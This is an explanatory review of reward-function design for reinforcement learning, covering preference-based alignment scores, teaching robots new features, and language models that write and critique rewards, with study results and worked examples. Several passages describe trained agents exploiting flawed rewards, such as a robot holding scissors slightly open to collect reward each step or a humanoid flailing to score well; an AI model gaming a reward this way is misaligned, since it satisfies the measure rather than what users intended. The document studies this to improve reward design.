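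The weights don't always need to be precise. In simulated arm movements, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* found hardly any difference between distance weights spanning three orders of magnitude, as long as the reward left out physical effort. When the reward included effort, weighting it too heavily could make the arm fail the task. Quite different weights also worked in Lunar Lander. One successful participant gave 10 for landing and −1 for distance, and another gave 1,000 and −2,000.

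### Learning the weights from the same preferences

One objection to adjusting weights by hand 44 times is that the software already has 148 preferences, and an algorithm could look for the weights that fit them best. Muslimani, Du and colleagues accept this objection and propose *Soft-TAC*, a version of the score that an algorithm can maximize.

The original score is unsuitable because it moves in jumps. As with the coffee robot's delivery reward between 1 and 19, a small change to a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the algorithm cannot tell which direction is better. Soft-TAC gives each pair partial credit and takes the average:

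Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and α controls how steep it is. With α = 1, a difference in returns of 0.1 that agrees with the person's preference scores about 0.1, and a difference of 3 scores 0.995. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones.

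The usual alternative, *cross-entropy*, applies a penalty that grows without limit as the difference in returns increases for a pair that the reward ranks against its label. One mislabelled pair can keep pulling the weights away from the values that suit all the others. Under Soft-TAC the penalty levels off, and the algorithm largely stops adjusting the weights to fit that pair. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, wrong labels do not change which reward is best, provided that each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward fits all the true preferences. Their experiments used α = 1, so the proof does not strictly cover them. Levelling off the penalty is also a drawback when the label is right and the reward is badly wrong, as it might be for a rare but dangerous situation.

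The lander results support the objection. Agents trained with weights that Soft-TAC learned from the expert's 148 preferences landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 63% for agents trained with rewards from people who had the score and 20% for those from people who didn't. Soft-TAC's lead was significant only over the 20%. Weights learned with cross-entropy led to 50%, which was not significantly worse than Soft-TAC. All ten sets of Soft-TAC weights scored between 0.81 and 0.88, at least as high as any participant's, but agents trained with them landed less reliably on average than agents trained with the default reward, which scored 0.62.

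Soft-TAC did better against cross-entropy in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. It learned a weight of about 7 for progress along the track from pairs of laps ranked by time, compared with 0.5 for cross-entropy. Cars trained with Soft-TAC's reward averaged 271 seconds per lap, and those trained with cross-entropy's averaged 278. Soft-TAC also learned rewards for aggressive and timid driving from experts' rankings of race videos. The timid cars had about one collision per race, compared with 24 for the aggressive ones. The timid rewards nevertheless scored about −0.27, which means they disagreed with the experts' preferences more often than they agreed.

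When both the features and the preferences are available, there is little reason to make a person tune the weights. The score is more useful for checking an existing reward, whether a person or an algorithm produced it. For example, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to grade learned rewards against a known true one. A person who writes a draft also contributes information that the comparisons may lack, such as a penalty for an accident that none of the clips shows.

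### Who would do the ranking?

In the partnership Muslimani and colleagues have in mind, someone who knows the task ranks behaviours and a practitioner writes the reward. A lay user would be better suited to ranking behaviours than to writing the reward, but neither study included lay users. All 22 people who used the interfaces were practitioners. The preferences came from a formula in the first study and from a researcher in the second.

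That researcher's preferences also reflected an understanding of landers. The researcher preferred a quick crash to a long hover that also ended in a crash, because the quick crash used less fuel. Another viewer might well choose the hover, and a different reward would then score higher. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

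A household user might also have to make many comparisons. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the score to filter machine-written rewards, with an AI model supplying the preferences. The score needed about 100 preferences to predict comfortably better than chance which reward would train the preferred driver, but their system collected at most 40 in a run.

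Ranking trajectories is a way to collect pairwise preferences with less effort, since a complete ranking of 12 trajectories gives 66 of them. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with a tool that let them compare groups of behaviours at once, although they found the ordinary one-pair-at-a-time tool easier to use.

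## When the reward lacks a feature the user cares about

Sliders, merged rewards and alignment scores all help a user find better numbers for features that someone else has chosen, but they don't help if the feature the user cares about is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. If the arm's reward measures only the cup's tilt and height above the table, the owner cannot tell it to keep away from the laptop.

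### Two paths with the same return

Suppose the arm crosses the desk in ten steps, with the cup upright and 0.2 metres above the table. It can pass over the laptop or well to one side. The reward adds up tilt and height over the run and multiplies each total by a weight:

| Path | Total tilt | Total height | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 × height weight |
| To one side | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 × height weight |

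The returns are equal for every pair of weights, so nothing the owner types affects which of these paths the arm prefers.

If the safe path takes 12 steps, its total height is 2.4, and any penalty on height makes the arm carry the cup over the laptop. A positive weight on height would make the safe path score higher, but the arm would then lift the coffee as high as it can reach and, like the coffee robot, could earn more reward by taking longer.

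A third feature solves the problem. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance to the laptop in metres. The feature is 0.3 directly above the laptop and 0 at 30 centimetres or more. If four steps of the risky path are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 metres from the laptop, the feature totals 0.6, and a weight of −10 lowers that path's score by 6 points, while the safe path's score doesn't change.

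A designer could include the laptop in advance, but next week the owner may worry about a phone or a sleeping cat.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In Bobu and colleagues' system, the robot first has to detect that its features are inadequate. Suppose the owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. The software calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on tilt and height. The owner's push changed neither, so the smallest push is zero. The larger the gap between the actual push and the smallest sufficient one, the lower the software's confidence in its features. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the owner to teach it a new feature.

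The owner could rate hundreds of arm positions for closeness to the laptop, but that would be a lot of work, and Bobu and colleagues point out that people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences. Their alternative is a *feature trace*. The owner places the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The software assumes the feature weakens along the way.

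A neural network then learns a function φ that gives each state a value for the new feature. For an earlier state s and a later state s′ on a trace, training raises the probability that s has the higher value:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Because this is a probability, the network can still learn from a trace if the owner's hand wobbles a little. A trace with 31 recorded positions gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons, so ten such traces give 4,650. Another 90 comparisons train the network to give all ten starting positions about the same value, and to do likewise for the ten end positions.

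Finally, the robot uses the earlier push that it could not explain to set the new feature's weight, so the owner has defined and weighted a feature without typing a number.

An expert could teach distance from the table or the laptop well with four traces. To test whether other people could too, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus, 11 of them men. Because of the pandemic, participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one. They practised on one feature and saw their results, then each gave ten traces for each of three other features: height above the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person, which counts for more in front of the person than at the side.

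The learned features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. They did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = 0.096), but as Bobu and colleagues note, this doesn't mean the two are equally good. Participants who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. This result comes from a subgroup of 12 people, but it is more encouraging than Ayalew and Wang's finding that goals-only users were confident whether or not their programs worked.

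All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and Bobu and colleagues caution that the results apply to people like them rather than to the general population. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach, but an owner who dislikes how the arm moves may not know whether the problem is its speed, its height or its distance from something. Some concerns, such as comfort, may be too abstract to show by moving the arm.

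When the robot lacked only one feature, a reward that used the participants' version of it was closer to the true reward than one that a neural network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. Experts, not the participants, supplied the corrections that set the weights. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the participants' features gave no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the mouse and the simulator, which is plausible, but small errors in several features may add up on a real arm too.

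### When the demonstrations say nothing about the laptop

Language models can now suggest features for a task, so the robot's list of features is more likely to include distance to the laptop. The right weight for that feature may still be unknown.

Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry the coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The three paths pass the laptop at 10, 25 and 40 centimetres. Perhaps this person doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps they weren't watching it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the problem with a formula for the probability that a person demonstrates a particular path:

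P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is a feature's total over the path, θ is its true weight, and β is how carefully the person attended to it. If β is 0 for the laptop, its weight θ disappears from the formula. Every value of that weight then fits the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't help.

The software looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the software compares each feature's variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to that feature. A language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as distance to a fork. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

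Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people who had moderate experience with robots. They guided a real arm by hand as it carried a mug, and the researchers told them to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from electronics and people. Everyone gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, first showed the path it would currently take, or named the neglected feature. Reward is on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test paths:

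| Guidance | Change in reward | Workload (0 to 100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot's current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Name of the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse unless the robot had named the feature. The improvement with the name was statistically significant but tiny, about 2% of the scale. Neither workload nor preferences differed significantly.

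Most of that improvement came from how the software used the demonstrations. When the robot had named the laptop, the software treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the laptop and relied on the old ones for everything else. Without this weighting, demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. In practice, though, this weighting is justified only if the software has told the person what to focus on. People who saw only the robot's path often misjudged which feature it had neglected.

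Participants could misunderstand a feature even when it was named. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some showed it a reasonable working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than before. Others kept the mug as far away as they could. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour with the name.

The explanation was also always correct, because the researchers had chosen which feature was neglected. The study therefore tests what people do with a correct explanation, while the simulations test whether the robot can identify the neglected feature itself.

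### Asking about one feature at a time

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle to demonstrate it again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the user choose between two paths instead. The software discards only what it inferred about the laptop, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths for which the user's choice should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most. These paths will usually differ in their distance from the laptop.

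In simulation, targeting the questions this way produced rewards that were on average 13% better than those from ordinary question selection after five questions, and 11% better after ten. In the user study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task in all four combinations of targeted or ordinary questions, with or without the sentence naming the feature. Workload was about 25 out of 100 without the sentence and about 17 with it, and targeting made no difference to workload. The sentence also helped people understand the purpose of the questions. However, participants gave no demonstrations of their own. The demonstrations that neglected the feature came from a simulated demonstrator.

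Asking the person to focus on the laptop has a drawback, because the software then assumes that the answer depends on nothing else. Suppose one path stays 50 centimetres from the laptop but tilts the cup, while the other passes at 20 centimetres with the cup upright. If the person chooses the second path to avoid a spill, the software treats the choice as a request to move closer to the laptop. One participant preferred to balance the features, which is a sensible way to choose a path but can lead the software to infer the wrong preference about the laptop.

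In the simulations, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, rewards learned with the sentence improved quickly and then got worse. The robot kept learning about the laptop but not about how to trade it off against the cup. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not tested this with people.

A feature can also have the right name but measure the wrong thing. In a kitchen test with a real robot arm carrying a knife, "distance to the stove" meant distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge and still count as a good distance away. A user who saw only a list of feature names would not discover this by answering questions about which path is better.

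When the features are right, a few comparisons can be enough to learn a reward close to the true one. In the user study for *CRED*, which designs new scenes to ask about, 25 people from a university campus answered six questions per task. The learned rewards had a median correlation with the true reward of 0.97 for moving objects over a table and 0.78 for a delivery route. The two competing methods reached 0.75 and 0.51 on the first task, and 0.57 and 0.38 on the second. People also reported less workload with CRED and found its questions easier. But if "electronics" had been missing from the table task's features, two paths that differed only in passing over a phone would have had identical feature values, and the software would have had no basis for choosing them as a question.

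### Correcting the list in ordinary words

Users can report a missing feature most directly by saying what is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, in which a person types a correction and a language model edits the robot's features. The model can add a feature, remove one, or widen one, for example from laptops to all electronics. The robot learns the feature weights separately, from demonstrations.

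One of the paper's examples shows why all three edits are useful:

| On the table | The user's correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | go near the bowl | add the bowl |
| Bowl and laptop | don't spill on the laptop | add the laptop |
| Bowl overlapping the laptop | ignore the bowl | remove the bowl |
| Phone overlapping the laptop | approves, and repeats the warning about the laptop | none |
| Phone alone | don't spill on the phone either | widen the laptop feature to electronics |

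In the fourth row, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is on the laptop. The user watches, sees nothing wrong and approves. The fault appears when someone puts the laptop away. A user cannot tell which features produced a robot's behaviour by watching it in one scene.

The researchers compared FLEX with two other methods. One only removes features from a long list, and the other, from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), only adds them. In a simulated task that required all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best). The method that only removes features scored 0.83, and the one that only adds them scored 0.69.

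Twelve people then used all three methods, typing five corrections with each. Five of them had little or no experience with robots, which makes this group closer to lay users than the one that taught features by moving an arm. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for doing the task well, understanding what they meant and leaving other things alone. They rated it significantly higher than the remove-only method only for understanding. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly, and the study did not measure workload with NASA-TLX.

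When the researchers later combined the participants' typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. The other two methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

In 105 scripted trials, the language model wrongly decided whether to add a feature 8.6% of the time, whether to widen one 5.7% of the time and whether to remove one 3.8% of the time. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one. FLEX also relies on the model's common sense, so it works poorly for unusual personal preferences. And if a user asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX ignores the request, because the laptop is already on its list and corrections cannot change weights.

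### What people do instead of writing numbers

These methods divide up the work of specifying a reward in different ways:

| Method | What the person does | Where the feature comes from | Where its weight comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | enters numbers | the designer's list | the person's number |
| Feature traces | moves the arm away from something | the person's movements | a push |
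| Guided demonstrations | shows the task with one feature in mind | the robot's list | the demonstrations |
| Targeted questions | chooses between two paths | the robot's list | the choices |
| Typed corrections | writes a sentence | the sentence | demonstrations |

Users of the last four don't have to decide whether to give the laptop a weight of −10 or −50, or work out how rewards add up over a run, so they avoid the step where P25 and most of the other experts went wrong. But none of these studies included a group that wrote a reward by hand, so they cannot show that people do better this way.

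The new work can also be tiring. Merker and colleagues compared workload across their two studies for people who had been told which feature to focus on. Physical demand averaged 31.7 out of 100 for guiding the arm and 3.8 for answering questions. The other workload measures averaged 22.7 for guiding and 20.1 for answering, which was not a significant difference. Answering questions was less physically demanding, but there is little evidence that it requires less thought.

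Participants in these studies were also given their goals. Merker and colleagues read out the objectives, the CRED team told people to avoid electronics, and the FLEX team showed them the path the robot should take. An owner at home has to realise without prompting that the robot should keep coffee away from the laptop, preferably before it spills any.

### Who decides what the input meant

All four alternatives face Rani and colleagues' objection that people lose some control over how the system interprets them. A robot has to infer what a demonstration means, and it can be wrong in ways the person never sees.

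Explanations gave people back some of that control, but the experiments don't show that they restored all of it. Knowing which feature the robot was unsure about helped people aim their demonstrations and understand the questions. It did not make them significantly more likely to say that the questions covered the important parts of the task (p = 0.113), and people did not significantly prefer having an explanation in either of Merker and colleagues' studies. With 12 people in each study, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. None of the researchers asked people what they thought the robot had learned from their input, which would be the obvious test of control.

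The explanations also covered only the information the robot needed. They didn't mention that the software would largely disregard everything else in a person's demonstration or answer. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether a feature matters. It could also report its conclusion afterwards, for example that it will now stay 30 centimetres from the laptop even if this makes the trip longer, and let the person reject it. Bobu and colleagues showed participants a picture of the features they had taught, but only after the teaching was over.

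Setting the numbers directly also gives users less control than it seems to. The owner of the two-feature robot can set both weights exactly, but the robot still carries coffee over the laptop because its reward has no feature for the laptop. When a feature is missing, the owner can influence the robot more by describing what they want in a sentence, even one the robot might misunderstand, than by typing any number.

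## Letting a language model write the reward from a description

FLEX has a language model edit a robot's list of features. A language model can also write the whole reward function from a request such as "bring the coffee to my desk", without the user seeing any weights or code. The user still has to describe the task well enough for the model to use, and recognise whether the trained robot does what they meant. Recent studies have examined both steps, but the "user" has usually been a researcher or a simulation.

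### From a sentence to reward code

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 twice for each request. First it filled in a template describing the motion in words. Then it turned that description into code that set the numbers in a reward of a fixed form, which in simplified notation is

R = −(w₁ × |x₁ − t₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − t₂| + …)

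Each x is a measured quantity, t is its target and w is its weight. If a user tells a robot dog to stand tall, for example, the model might set a target height of 0.5 metres with a weight of 10. The robot then loses 2 points per step while its body is at 0.3 metres and nothing once it reaches 0.5. Every term is a penalty that falls to zero at the target, so the robot cannot collect small bonuses like the ones that kept the coffee robot hovering.

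The system's optimizer continuously replans the motion as the robot moves, with no training run, so the user sees the result immediately and can type a correction. Yu and colleagues designed 17 tasks for a simulated robot dog and a simulated arm with a hand, including sitting, rolling over and opening a tap. The system reliably completed 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a version in which the language model chained together ready-made skills. Yu and colleagues argue that this approach could let non-technical users steer robots. But experts had written the template and chosen the quantities, so users could still ask only for things that those quantities measured.

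*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward code of any form. An expert first summarises the environment as a set of Python classes that show what the code can measure. Returning error messages to the model when its code crashed cut the share of faulty code from 10% to almost zero. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the resulting rewards trained agents about as well as expert-tuned rewards, or better.

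*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single draft with a search, using GPT-4. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 reward functions. The software trains an agent on each one that runs, keeps the best, and gives GPT-4 a record of how each part of that reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations. Writing many drafts also protects against bugs. If each draft had an independent 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is 1 in 65,536.

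Eureka ran five separate searches of five rounds each, and its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Both the searches and the final comparison used a *fitness function*, a program that scores how well a trained agent does the task. Ma and colleagues took the fitness functions from the benchmarks, and for many tasks the function recorded only success or failure.

With a fitness function that counted deliveries, Eureka would have discarded the reward that made the coffee robot hover. Nobody would have had to calculate the robot's behaviour in advance, because Eureka tests each reward by trying it out. But a fitness function that counts only deliveries would accept a robot that spills half the cup, and a household user has no fitness function.

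### Where a person can step in

The name for this kind of search is *iterative reward design*, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* breaks it down into stages. A person could contribute to most of them:

| Stage | What the software does | What a user could add |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | a language model writes reward functions | a description of the task |
| Check | it runs the code and may test it on stored trajectories | examples of good and bad behaviour |
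| Train | it trains an agent on each reward | nothing |
| Evaluate | it scores the agents or has a model watch them | preferences between videos |
| Select and revise | it keeps the best rewards and asks for new versions | comments on what went wrong |

The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that rebuilds 14 published methods in this common form. It compares six of them, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. One run of Eureka's method, in which the robot had to press a button, shows why the later stages matter. All eight of the model's first reward functions passed the code checks, but the agent trained on the best one succeeded in 89% of its attempts, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

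*REvolve* (2024) has people evaluate rewards by comparing videos of trained agents. The software converts their choices into a fitness score for each reward, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. GPT-4 then mutates and combines the higher-rated rewards, guided by people's written comments. REvolve also did best on three of BIRD's four groups of tasks, but BIRD's version used the benchmarks' own scores instead of human preferences, so that result is evidence for the search method, not for the human feedback.

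Xie and colleagues had people comment on videos of the robots' behaviour. A simulated four-legged robot told to lie down lay the wrong way up, and one sentence about which side should face upwards fixed this. In the harder task of stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. The comments helped most when the model had started from a relevant example of expert code, and less when its first draft was weaker.

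Xie and colleagues say this setup lets general users take part without expertise in programming or reinforcement learning. In their experiments, however, they played the general user themselves. They saw only the video and a graph of the agent's progress, not the code. But they knew how rewards work and what sort of comment a language model could use, whereas a lay user might just say that the robot keeps dropping things.

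Waiting for an agent to train may discourage users as much as having to word the description. Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train one agent, depending on the task, so a first draft and two rounds of comments could take up to 30 hours. BIRD's searches usually trained 40 agents each, and users are unlikely to want to watch 40 videos.

### Code that runs and rewards that fail

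Language models now write reward code that nearly always runs and looks sensible. While developing a new method, the BIRD team tried a further check, which required each reward function to score an expert demonstration higher than random movement. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates.

The remaining faults appear only in training. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which simulated robot hands had to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the agent learned to hold them slightly open and collect that reward at every step, the same fault as in the coffee robot example. In another task, two hands had to lift a pot. The model rewarded the pot's upward speed, a signal that seems relevant but was so erratic that learning collapsed.

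Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka and a method of their own ten times each on five tasks. Their method needs only a written description and has the language model invent the measures of success as well as the reward. Averaged over the ten runs, both methods' rewards did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. The best of the ten runs was often much better than the average. With the new method, it beat the default on several tasks, including balancing a pole and opening a cabinet.

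The language model was gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, and each round had eight candidates instead of Eureka's original 16, so a stronger model would probably fail less often. Still, someone who runs such a system once may well get a bad result. Running it ten times helps only if the user can tell which result is best, and Cardenoso and Caarls judged this with measures they had written themselves, such as a drone's average distance from its target.

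More rounds of revision may not fix this either. BIRD found that the gains shrank from round to round, and suggests that this is because later rounds mostly adjust the weights without changing the structure of the reward. If the first draft has no term for how hard the robot presses, the search may never add one unless someone mentions it.

### How much a description tells the model

A description can leave out details that matter. Xie and colleagues point out that someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door, although pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture. A user who sees the robot grab the edge can add the missing instruction.

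One might expect a sufficiently detailed description to solve the problem from the start. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) tested this in simulations of three long tasks: setting lockdown rules during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. For each task, the researchers took two existing reward functions and treated each in turn as what somebody wanted. They then asked Google's Gemini 3 to write a reward, giving it one of three things:

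- only the task and the available measurements
- an everyday description of the kind a careful person might write
- a detailed description, with rates of exchange between the objectives, based on the true reward's code

They scored each result against the true reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement.

For one of the insulin rewards, Gemini 3 scored 0.16 without a description, 0.27 with the everyday one and 0.21 with the detailed one. These are averages of three runs with standard errors of 0.17 to 0.29, so they do not show that either description helped. In each of the three domains, the detailed description of the first reward did not produce a well-aligned result. Descriptions did help with simpler rewards. When the true reward was just the average speed of all the vehicles, the score rose from 0.67 without a description to 0.94 with the everyday one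 and 1.00 with the detailed one.

The detailed descriptions are less complete than they look. The insulin description gives a unit of glucose risk the same penalty as a unit of insulin, but it defines the risk only as a "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose, without giving the formula. The equal penalty is of little use to a language model that has to guess how to calculate the risk.

Some of the true rewards are also odd. One of the pandemic rewards includes a political penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are low. In its formula, moving up one level when nobody is infected subtracts 10 points, while a step of the strictest lockdown subtracts 0.1. One such increase is therefore as bad as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown, in a run of 192 steps. The everyday description puts public health first and adds that the agent should "really resist" such increases. No reader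 would infer a 10-point penalty from that, so part of the failure comes from a target that few people would have chosen.

Real people do have odd priorities, though, and would find them no easier to put into words. A language model, not a person, wrote these descriptions from the true rewards, and the "everyday" version is the researchers' guess at what a careful person could supply.

### Comparing imagined outcomes

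The same paper proposes a method called EARS, which asks for choices between outcomes instead of prompting directly for a finished reward. In the first stage, Gemini 3 plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator, who discuss what might matter in the task. They drop anything they cannot measure with the available data, write a short Python function for each remaining feature, and estimate the range of each feature's total over a run.

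In the second stage, the software generates pairs of outcomes by picking totals at random from those ranges. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare. The software selects the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still possible, and a person or program judges which outcome is better.

Here is a made-up example with two features, days of critical illness per 100 people and weeks of strict lockdown:

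| Question | Outcome A | Outcome B | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days, 10 weeks | 5 days, 2 weeks | A | a day of illness is worse than 4 weeks of lockdown |
| 2 | 4 days, 14 weeks | 5 days, 2 weeks | B | a day of illness is better than 12 weeks of lockdown |

After the person answers two questions, the weight on a day of illness must be between 4 and 12 times the weight on a week of lockdown. This requires no typed numbers, agent training or simulations. Shi and Knox suggested such questions for non-experts, and EARS automates both the questions and the earlier step of deciding what to measure.

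The researchers tested EARS with two kinds of answers. Some came from a formula fitted to the true reward, and others from Gemini 3 after it had read one of the descriptions. The table shows four of the six rewards, with Gemini 3 answering:

| True reward | Everyday description: direct prompt | Everyday description: EARS | Detailed description: direct prompt | Detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
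| Pandemic, without the political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The gain is very large for the first insulin reward and small for the others. This suggests that the model could use the description to choose between outcomes but not to set suitable weights. The same may be true of people who know what they want but cannot write a reward.

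EARS did poorly on the remaining two rewards. On the other traffic reward, it scored 0.20 with the detailed description and did worse than direct prompting with the everyday one. On the pandemic reward with the political cost, it scored 0.32 with the detailed description. It reached 0.73 on the same task when the answers came from the true reward, so its features can't have been the main problem. The description apparently lacked information Gemini 3 needed to answer correctly, and only the person who held the preference could have supplied it.

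It is unknown whether a person could do so in practice. Reaching 0.73 took 2,000 simulated answers, which would take a person more than five hours at ten seconds each. Many of the imagined outcomes are also physically impossible, such as a pandemic with no restrictions and hardly any illness. The researchers leave human labelling to future work and say it is an open question whether people can reason about such cases. They also did not train agents on the finished rewards. A reward can rank behaviours well and still be hard to learn from, as some of the lunar lander rewards were.

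### Can a user tell by watching?

Every method that relies on human feedback assumes that people can see from a video whether an agent has done its job. When two of BIRD's authors rated clips of trained agents, their ratings matched the benchmarks' scores well only on simple tabletop tasks. The averages for the 257 clips, on a scale from 0 to 1, show which way the ratings were off:

| Tasks | Correlation | Average human rating | Average benchmark score |
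|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks (Meta-World) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Standard movement tasks (Gym MuJoCo) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Care tasks (Assistax) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The two weak correlations have opposite causes. On the care tasks, the raters were too generous because they saw the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell at that camera distance whether the tool was touching its target. This is the dangerous kind of error, because a user would approve a robot that isn't doing the job. However, the correlation estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

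On the humanoid tasks the raters were much stricter than the benchmark, and they were probably right. An untrained viewer would have judged the motion better than the benchmark's reward, which the agents earned by staying upright and moving forward at the right speed, even while flailing about. Nine of the 67 clips earned at least 75% of the full reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To show that the reward was at fault, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

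The robot that pressed on a patient's arm while scratching an itch shows both problems. It pressed with a force of 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored badly on a second measure in the same simulator, one that represents the patient's preferences. A viewer might easily miss the excessive force, since a simulated patient need not flinch. A user who had typed "scratch my arm" would not have thought to add that the robot shouldn't crush it.

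The raters also agreed less about whether the robot did the task in the way they expected (correlation of 0.54) than about whether it completed the task (0.83). Lay viewers could disagree with each other more than these raters did.

### Having a model watch instead

A model that understands images can judge an agent's runs when people cannot watch 40 videos. In BIRD, Claude Opus 5 looked at 20 frames from each run and judged how far the agent had completed the task. One method that relied on this judge, and never saw the benchmark's score during its search, ranked second of the eight methods tested. A written description and a model judge can therefore replace a fitness function, at least when the goal is a high benchmark score.

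The judge became less accurate as the agents improved. Its ratings of the best policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice its error on weak ones. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 for weak and strong policies alike. The judge could distinguish very poor policies from promising ones but had trouble distinguishing good from very good. It also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant part of the action, which the researchers noticed only because they watched the clips themselves.

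*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's criticism of video of the learned behavior to guide revisions to the reward. For instance, a reward for moving forward may teach a robot dog to pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, which earns a high return but isn't the trot the user asked for. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro watches the dog from several angles and describes what is wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the next reward. The system saves every attempt in a tree, so it can return to an earlier reward if a revision makes things worse.

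The researchers compared ROOT with five other methods on seven movement tasks. A measure of the robot's gait and a panel of three other video models judged the results. For trotting, they came out as follows:

| Method | Measured accuracy | Video models' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 |
| Eureka | 79.6% | 4.67 |
| Language to Rewards | 9.8% | 4.61 |
| LAPP, which learns from a model's preferences | 0.0% | 3.94 |

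Accuracy is the product of scores for staying up, keeping the right speed, moving the correct legs together and moving smoothly, so a robot that fails on one of them scores near zero. ROOT's researchers had removed LAPP's usual handwritten reward, which put LAPP at a disadvantage. The video models gave nearly the same rating to a robot with 10% accuracy as to one with 87%. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings alone cannot establish that a gait is correct.

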